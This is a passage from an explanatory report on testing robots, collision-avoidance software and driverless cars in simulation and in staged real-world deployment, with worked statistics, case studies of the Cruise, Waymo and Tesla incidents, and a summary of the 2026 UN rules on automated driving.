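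The comparison covers only one game and one algorithm, and a second training run in each version might have given different scores. The 100 test games measure how much one agent's results vary, but they don't show how much results would differ between training runs. The comparison also tests a weak form of simulation, because the agent trained in simulation saw only the original game images. Randomizing those images, as OpenAI did for its robot hand, might have prevented the Breakout agent's failure, and 19 days would have been enough for about 64 such training runs.

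Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies for the Open Ant robot in a simulator whose motor settings they had matched to the real robot, then ran ten of them on it for ten minutes each. All ten walked in the right direction, even though the training used no domain randomization. The policies relied mainly on joint and motion sensors instead of camera images, which probably made the transfer easier. But choosing the policy with the best simulated score would have missed five that did better on the real robot. The experiment does not show whether training on the real robot works better, because the policies trained that way used different settings.

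### Where real practice is affordable

Real practice has the clearest advantage over simulation where the physics is hard to model. Luo and colleagues describe the motion of a flexible whip through air as intractably complex, but their robot learned to use one in an hour and a quarter. A timing belt is also hard to model because it bends unpredictably. Building an accurate simulator for either could easily take longer than the training.

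The small amount of data is a bigger problem for safety than for skill. HIL-SERL's card policy learned from less than an hour of movement, compared with thousands of simulated years for OpenAI's robot hand. An accident that happens once in 100,000 steps has about a 27% chance of occurring at least once in 32,000 steps. The robot will probably not encounter it during practice, in which case the robot can't learn to avoid it and engineers can't estimate how common it is. More robots would help, as they did for Google's grasping arms, but each one adds cost and puts more equipment at risk from mistakes.

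Training on real data avoids a fidelity gap only while the robot stays where it trained. A new kitchen has different light, cups and people. Pretraining on varied data helps, and π∗0.6's laundry folding in a new home is encouraging, but a two-hour demonstration is far too short to measure how often rare accidents happen.

In most of these projects, the worst likely outcome was a broken leg on a small robot, a ruined computer part or spilled coffee. The researchers followed another of the 2016 remedies, which lets an agent explore freely only where its mistakes are recoverable. Their results support that remedy but are not evidence that the same precautions would work around children or in a hospital.

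Some systems cannot offer such a setting. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls circuit breakers in a power grid and does not know how long real breakers take to respond. If it switches several in quick succession, it could cause a short circuit, a fire or a blackout. The agent would have to learn about the delay in a simulator, after an engineer had measured it on real breakers.

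## Aircraft and driverless cars: searching simulation for rare failures

A robot arm that practises for an hour will probably never encounter an accident that happens once in 100,000 steps. Engineers of airliners and driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale, because the accidents they worry about most are rare and deadly. They often use a simulator to test a finished system rather than to train one. In rare-event search, a separate program explores the simulated world, steering it towards failures that random testing would almost never produce.

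### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run n times without failing, and let p be its true chance of failing on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, a robot that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still fail about 3% of the time.

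Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

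A record without deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To measure a rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. That would take 400 years, and about 96 people would die during the test. Less severe harm is easier to measure. A fleet that drove 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone would show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that it may be impossible to measure the risk of death accurately until many of the cars are already on the road.

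The miles must also come from the same system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that they assume the car and its use stay the same. A software update or a new city therefore weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

Simulation avoids the deaths, but random testing in a simulator still takes an enormous number of runs. In n runs, the expected number of failures is n × p, and chance makes the actual number vary by about √(n × p). The relative error of the estimated rate is therefore about

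√(n × p) / (n × p) = 1 / √(n × p).

A 10% error requires n × p = 100, or about a hundred failures. If a failure happens once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs.

### The likeliest collision

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects approaching aircraft and instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

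Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the most likely failure of the system under test. It treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent controls the system's surroundings. Finding an arbitrary failure would not be very informative, because a simulator can almost always produce one. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

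1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that may conflict, using a statistical model fitted to US radar data. Both aircraft carry the actual ACAS X software.
2. Every simulated second, the search program selects what the pilots do, except where they are obeying an ACAS X instruction.
3. Its reward for each selection is the logarithm of that selection's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn a higher total.
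4. If the encounter ends in a near-collision, the program receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so it can learn from close misses before it has found any failure.
5. The program simulates 2,000 encounters from the same starting positions. It returns more often to selections that have earned high rewards but keeps trying new ones, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At the end it reports the sequence with the highest total.

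For example, a near-collision that needs two unusual manoeuvres, each with a probability of 0.01, scores ln 0.01 + ln 0.01 = −9.2 before the bonus. One that needs three such manoeuvres scores −13.8, so the program favours the first.

The program selects seeds for the simulator's random-number generators instead of setting the pilots' movements directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated to control in every detail. The same seed always gives the same random draw, so Lee and colleagues could test ACAS X without seeing its internal state and replay any failure exactly.

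The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The search results are not collision rates, because the program was designed to cause collisions.

Many of the two-aircraft failures needed an unlucky combination of events. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its instruction but before the pilot responded, so one aircraft began to climb when it was already below the other. The most important three-aircraft failure came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, so they gained no separation.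 The ACAS X developers already knew about this flaw, so finding it is good evidence that the search can find real problems.

The simulator's assumptions limited what the search could find. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots obeyed every instruction, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after later ones. A simulated pilot could steer the wrong way during the delay but not afterwards. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS had instructed them to climb. A search in this simulator could not have produced a crew that kept descending against a TCAS instruction.

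### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Adaptive stress testing doesn't estimate how often failures happen. Importance sampling does, by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal operation and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimated rate over n runs is

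(1/n) × (the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. If nothing else causes a crash, the crash rate is one per million trips. Random testing would need 100 million runs to estimate that rate to within 10%.

Now suppose the tester makes a pedestrian step out in half of all runs. Each crash then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 include a pedestrian and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. Its relative error is again about 10%, because it is based on about 100 crashes, but the test needed only 1/5,000 as many runs.

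The method can also fail badly without any sign of it. Suppose that on one trip in a million the car also meets a wrong-way driver and always crashes, which doubles the true rate to two in a million. If the tester didn't think of this case and left its probability unchanged, 20,000 runs have a 2% chance of including it. The other 98% of the time, the estimate will be about half the true rate. If a wrong-way driver does appear, that crash counts as a full 1 and the estimate is about 25 times too high. The average over many repeated tests is correct, but almost every individual test is misleading. If the tester's q gives wrong-way drivers a probability of zero, the average is wrong too.

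A good q therefore has to cover every kind of failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) learns q with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws scenarios and shifts q towards the most dangerous ones. The scenarios differ in the starting positions and speeds of other road users and in how other drivers behave. The method needs a score for how close each run came to a crash, because otherwise nearly all runs look equally safe.

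### Failures that random testing missed

Some failures give no such warning. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested agents using only whether each run had failed. One kind of agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the humanoid's starting pose, but only from the range used in training.

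A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely for a network to learn which poses were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues instead trained the network on runs from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often. They trained it to predict f(x), the chance of failure from starting condition x.

To find a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions x and runs only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, f(x), repeating until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws conditions at random, runs each one with probability √f(x), and corrects the estimate with importance weights. The square root gives the smallest error when f is accurate and chance still affects the result of each run.

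| | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Average runs to find one crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Average runs to find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the crash rate within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Runs to estimate the fall rate within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give the median of five agents, and the rate estimates have 95% confidence. Guided testing speeds up finding a failure far more than estimating the failure rate, because a search can stop at one failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. For the humanoid, random testing needed 77 hours on average to find one fall, so finding a hundred would take more than ten months. Guided testing needed six minutes to find one, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

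By the rule of three, ruling out a fall rate of one in 110,000 would take about 330,000 runs without a fall, and the agent had trained for only 300,000. A developer who ran as many random tests as training runs could easily see no falls. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the tester could not rank those 36. The version chosen by guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

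Rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training often found failures much faster than random testing. For one humanoid agent it found none, even though the agent still fell from other poses, so an agent can learn to handle its old failures without becoming safe in general.

The guided method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If training introduces a new weakness, f may be low in the very situations where the agent now fails. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running the random tester alongside the guided one and using the random tester's estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

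### A real car in simulated traffic

Danger can arise at any moment of a drive, so the tester has to control other vehicles throughout. Each weight is then a product over many moments and can become as extreme as the weights for the long robot logs discussed earlier. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids this by interfering rarely. The surrounding cars normally behave as they do in recorded traffic. At a critical moment, a neural network sets the probability that one selected car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. At all other moments p and q are equal, so the weight doesn't change.

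In a related task, crashes were so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn anything useful. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the non-critical moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, which cut 99.8% of the time steps in their basic highway experiment.

In that experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic it crashed about 1.6 times in ten million drives, so estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives. In the adversarial traffic it crashed about 3 times in a thousand drives, and the weighted estimate reached the same precision after 91,000 drives on average, making it about 2,100 times faster. A second driving model could also be tested about a thousand times faster in the adversarial traffic than in natural traffic, without retraining the adversarial traffic.

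The team checked the weighted crash rates against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic, and they agreed for each type of crash. Another way of training the network had produced traffic that underestimated the crash rate, and without the slow test, that error could have made the car seem safer than it was.

Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln car with open-source driving software on two test tracks. The other vehicles existed only in software, so crashing into one did no damage. The estimates reached 30% precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, about 100,000 times as many.

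These track tests used a real engine, brakes and steering, which a purely simulated test has to model. But nobody could drive 20 million real laps to check the estimates. With so few tests, they could easily have missed a type of crash that the adversarial traffic seldom produced. The traffic model came from recorded human driving, which Feng and colleagues assume represents the real world. They varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, temporary events such as roadworks, or other conditions that a full test should include.

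### Simulators that generate video

In a conventional simulator, programmers must build the hazards by hand. A video-generating model learns from huge numbers of recordings, so it can produce scenes that nobody programmed. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator of this kind in February 2026. The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

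Waymo shows simulated scenes with a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can change the car's path, rearrange the road and its users, or describe the change they want in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what the car's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and claims that they create a more rigorous safety benchmark, but its announcement includes no measured comparison with reality. The company could test the realism of common scenes by regenerating recorded drives and checking whether its driving software makes the same decisions in both versions. This is much harder for events its cars have never recorded, which are the main reason to use the model. The model can also generate a tornado on request without estimating how often a car will meet one, so it does not supply the p(x)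 that importance sampling needs.

Google DeepMind's robotics team compared a video simulator with reality in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). They adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the next images from four cameras. The policy receives these images and plans its next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

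The team tested eight policies on five tasks and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths to the scenes, and recreated the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that having to handle an unfamiliar object would lower success most and extra toys least. The correlation between its predictions and the real success rates was 0.86, but this figure is very uncertain because it covers only a handful of conditions.

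The simulator also revealed unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and when asked to close a laptop, it left a pair of scissors inside, which could break the screen. The real robot made the same mistakes when the team recreated both scenes with props. These are selected examples, however, and Choromanski and colleagues do not report how often the simulator predicted a danger that did not occur in reality, or how often it missed a real one.

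Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator handles contact poorly, especially with small objects, and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. Its low success rates can hide danger, even though they may seem cautious. If a simulated robot keeps dropping a knife that the real robot can hold, the test will never show it carrying the knife towards someone.

### From found failures to a failure rate

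When a search finds no failures, the rule of three cannot be used to bound the failure rate, because the rule applies only to runs drawn at random from normal operation and a search deliberately draws other runs. When Lee and colleagues' program found no near-collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

An estimated rate has a different weakness, because its accuracy depends on the assumed p(x). If pedestrians step out three times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Pedestrians might also step out more often once they expect driverless cars to stop.

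Real data can correct some of these assumptions. An event that happens on one trip in 10,000 takes about a million recorded trips to measure with 10% error, which is feasible for a large fleet. Simulation can then estimate how often the event leads to a crash. This works well when an accident results from fairly common events. But a wrong-way driver who appears on one trip in a million takes 100 million trips to measure, so this approach still requires a very large amount of real driving. If the small errors behind the coupling bound could also change the chance of a crash by one in 100,000 over a whole trip, the true crash rate could be eleven times an estimate of one in a million.

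A failure found in simulation can be useful even without a reliable estimate of how often it would occur. The three-aircraft flaw was in the actual ACAS X software, and the robot made its mistake with the scissors on a real table. Engineers can replay a failure, check whether it depends on a quirk of the simulator, recreate it safely and fix it. They can also add it to the agent's training. A false alarm wastes some of their time, but that matters little if other alarms reveal dangers that would otherwise first appear in an accident.

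This reply works best when a fix has no serious drawback. ACAS X could protect better against sudden manoeuvres by alerting pilots earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts. In some encounters it alerts later than TCAS, and Lee and colleagues identify this as a cause of some near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X. To decide whether to accept later alerts, the developers needed at least rough estimates of how often near-collisions and unnecessary alerts would occur. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS and reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set.

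## Driverless cars: from simulation to shadow mode to public roads

A crash rate estimated in simulation depends on assumptions about traffic that only real driving can check. But real driving puts people at risk, so companies usually release driverless cars in stages, exposing more people only as the evidence improves. Driverless cars are the fullest working example of the sequence Amodei and colleagues expected in 2016, with simulation first and then cautious experience in the world.

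### Seven stages

| Stage | At risk | New evidence | What should hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Behaviour in millions of chosen situations | Engineers can explain every serious failure, and the simulator reproduces recorded drives |
| Closed course | Staff and test cars | Real brakes, tyres and sensors | Stopping distances and sensor readings match the simulation |
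| Shadow mode | Nobody beyond the risks of ordinary driving | Real streets, without control of the car | The software seldom disagrees with good drivers about anything important |
| Human safety driver | The public, if the driver reacts too late | How other people respond to the car | Drivers rarely have to prevent a crash |
| Driverless with staff | The public and employees | Whether the car copes when nobody can grab the wheel | A confused car stops somewhere safe |
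| Public service | Passengers and everyone nearby | Crash rates over millions of miles | Injury rates are below those of human drivers |
| Wider area | More people, in unfamiliar places | Rarer failures and local differences | The earlier checks still hold for the new roads and software |

Companies overlap or skip some of these stages, and they keep simulating after release. California writes part of the sequence into law, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use.

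Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Within each city the company still expands gradually. Waymo (2026) says it carried hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa before letting anyone there download the app and hail a car. It also says its driving system undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads.

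The rule of three from the previous section helps show how large the next stage of driving can safely be. If a fleet has driven 1 million miles without a particular kind of failure, its operator can be 95% confident that the failure happens fewer than three times per million miles. If the next stage covers 10 million miles, the operator should be prepared for as many as 30 failures. If it adds only 1 million miles, doubling the total, that number falls to three. Staging therefore limits the harm an unknown fault does before someone notices it, but it cannot guarantee that the next stage will be harmless.

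### What shadow mode can measure

In shadow mode, driving software runs on live sensor data while a person drives the car. The software computes what it would do but doesn't control the steering or pedals.

Tesla is the company best known for this method because it can run software in its customers' cars. At a company event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, described a network that predicted when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla ran the network silently, collected the cases it got wrong and used them to retrain it. Shadow mode suits this task because the prediction doesn't affect the other car, and the recording shows within a few seconds whether that car cut in.

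Decisions are harder to check. Suppose a person waits to turn left across traffic, but the software would have turned. The recording then shows only what happened when the person waited, such as the oncoming car keeping its speed because nobody pulled out in front of it.

An engineer could insert the turning car into the recording and see a crash, but the real oncoming driver might have braked. The engineer could instead simulate an oncoming driver who reacts, but then the result depends on how readily the simulated driver brakes. Shadow mode was supposed to replace such assumptions with data.

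Shadow mode can also hide errors that build up. If software in control of a car let it drift 1 cm to the left every tenth of a second, the car would move half a metre in five seconds, perhaps into the next lane. In shadow mode the human driver keeps the car centred, so the log contains fifty disagreements of 1 cm, each of which looks harmless.

Shadow mode is therefore more useful for finding situations to investigate than for estimating a crash rate. If a driver brakes hard when the software would have carried on, an engineer should find out why they differed, though the driver may have been wrong to brake.

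### Safety drivers, and how Waymo and Tesla differ

With a safety driver on board, the software controls the car and other road users react to it. But once the driver takes over, the recording again doesn't show what would have happened if the software had kept control.

Waymo has used simulation to fill this gap. In 2020 it published data from 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without them around Phoenix. It counted 47 collisions and other contacts, 18 on the road and 29 in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Leaving out the simulated contacts would have credited the software with the drivers' skill, but including them made the count depend on how Waymo modelled other people's reactions.

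A safety driver also has to pay attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

Waymo used trained employees for this stage, whereas Tesla relied largely on its customers. From October 2020 Tesla gave a growing number of customers test versions of its Full Self-Driving software, which they had to supervise. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars with the software after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, found that cars using it could go straight from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely at a stop sign. In October 2025 the regulator opened another investigation, covering about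 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane.

Tesla's approach gives it far more driving data, from more places, than a fleet of test cars could collect. But it relies on customers to supervise the software, which people do badly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) warns that drivers can lose attention because watching partial automation is monotonous, and that many trust it too much. Crash rates for supervised cars also leave out the crashes that customers prevented, so they cannot show how safe the software would be without supervision.

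For its taxi service, Tesla moved closer to Waymo's sequence. It started in Austin in June 2025 with invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began sending out a few cars without the employee. Outsiders have found it hard to compare companies. When IIHS studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024, only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the proportions of different kinds of crash, which does not require mileage but cannot show whether a company's cars crash often.

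### The Cruise pedestrian case

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved again. Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after some collisions, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

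The public findings do not show whether Cruise had ever simulated such a case, but the most likely explanation seems to be that the scenario was missing. The searches in the previous section looked for collisions, so what the car did after the first impact did not affect the result. A simulator could also have included the scenario but modelled it wrongly. For example, if it gave the planning software the woman's true position, it would not have reproduced the perception system's misjudgment of the impact.

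Real driving was also unlikely to reveal the fault in time. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. If Cruise's estimate was right, the chance of such a collision over that distance was about 5% to 39%.

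Less than eight weeks before the crash, California had allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the car dragging the woman. Cruise disputed this. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Better simulation would not have fixed this part of the failure, because a regulator deciding whether a company may expand needs to know what happened at the current stage.

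### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Similar reports came from Austin. Waymo traced the problem to software that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

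Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it now performed better than human drivers in these situations. In December it issued a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which consisted of a software update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo also tested its software that month using the Austin school district's buses. But the violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January.

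One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account of events on 12 January runs as follows:

1. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
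3. The assistant answered "No", though the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.
4. The car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

A lack of school buses in the simulated tests is unlikely to explain these failures, because school buses are common on American roads. Waymo's description suggests that the original fault was in deciding when to start moving again. A simulated test would have missed this fault if it ended once the car had stopped, or if its bus gave clearer signals than real buses do. Waymo does not say in its public account what its tests contained.

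On 12 January the software stopped the car and asked a remote assistant for help, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. A simulator could reveal that risk only if it modelled the remote assistants as well as the car. Assistants sometimes misread a video image, and engineers would need data on how often they do. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so Waymo could be right that its cars handle school buses better than people do. But that comparison is less reassuring for a fleet, because a fault in shared software affects every car that runs it, while a careless driver affects only one route. A fix can reach all the cars just as quickly, but it has to work, and the November update did not end the problem.

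Cameras on the buses, not any stage of Waymo's release, documented many of the violations. Crash statistics could not have revealed them because the cars hit nobody.

Companies also use simulation to interpret real crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Nobody can check the estimate for the human driver directly, for the same reason that shadow mode cannot show what an untaken action would have caused. The comparison also assumes that the human would have approached at the same speed, although a careful driver might have gone more slowly outside a school.

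### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
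|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

Some of the crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events. They account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

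The benchmark leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the count of all injuries, Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply the correction to the figure for serious injuries.

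An independent study by IIHS found a smaller but still large difference. It used crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The same simple calculation gives an interval of about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

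Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two numbers can both be correct, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use. The reported reduction can depend heavily on these choices of method.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study by Kusano and colleagues in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles was 80% below the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a later paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, extended the work to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against a benchmark of 404. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was much smaller, with 88 against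 a benchmark of 169.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has driven close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required for a comparison with human drivers, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that includes crashes regardless of fault must include this death, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's software also changed repeatedly over the miles it has driven.

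This record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they serve. It is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of Waymo's simulations, because the result also depends on the sensors, the maps, the remote assistants and the choice of streets, and because the published comparison is with human drivers rather than with a crash rate predicted by simulation.

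### How regulators judge simulated evidence

A regulator cannot wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before approving a car, so it has to decide how far to trust simulation. The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards has developed a "multi-pillar" method. A French government document, DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), lists the pillars as audits, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. Simulation covers many situations cheaply, and the physical tests check whether it is accurate. An audit examines how the company finds hazards and responds to them, which neither simulation nor physical tests can show.

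Before relying on simulated results, the regulator assesses the credibility of the tools that produced them. The European Union has required this for fully automated vehicles since European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The assessment covers five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how closely its results reproduce real measurements.
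- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** whether the people who run it have suitable training and procedures.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the particular car and the conditions in which the car will operate.

For instance, a manufacturer might brake a real car on a dry track, repeat the test in simulation and compare the stopping distances. Close agreement would support simulated tests of dry braking at similar speeds, but it would be little evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice and no evidence that its pedestrians behave like real ones. Engineers can validate a simulator directly only where they can run a real test, so its results for the most dangerous crashes always involve some extrapolation.

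The new UN rules address part of this problem. An amendment proposed in June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. In a case like Cruise's, if the document stated that simulated runs ended at the first collision, an assessor could have asked for evidence about what the car did next. Under related guidance, assessors may also vary the manufacturer's scenarios to check that its evidence is representative. This helps catch cars that perform well only in the manufacturer's exact tests.

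The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. In the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This approach gives companies room to use new methods, but approval then depends on how well an assessor can find the weak points in a long argument that the manufacturer wrote.

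The forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, in two versions. One is a global technical regulation, which governments have to carry over into national law. It suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The other is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, which will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. That is later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) suggested when it expected the framework to enter into force in roughly a month.

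Monitoring after release matters most for failures that simulation and testing have missed, and it requires good data. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, believes the US system is not ready for a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, so the regulator cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them.

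## Agent World Model and other synthetic software for training language-model agents

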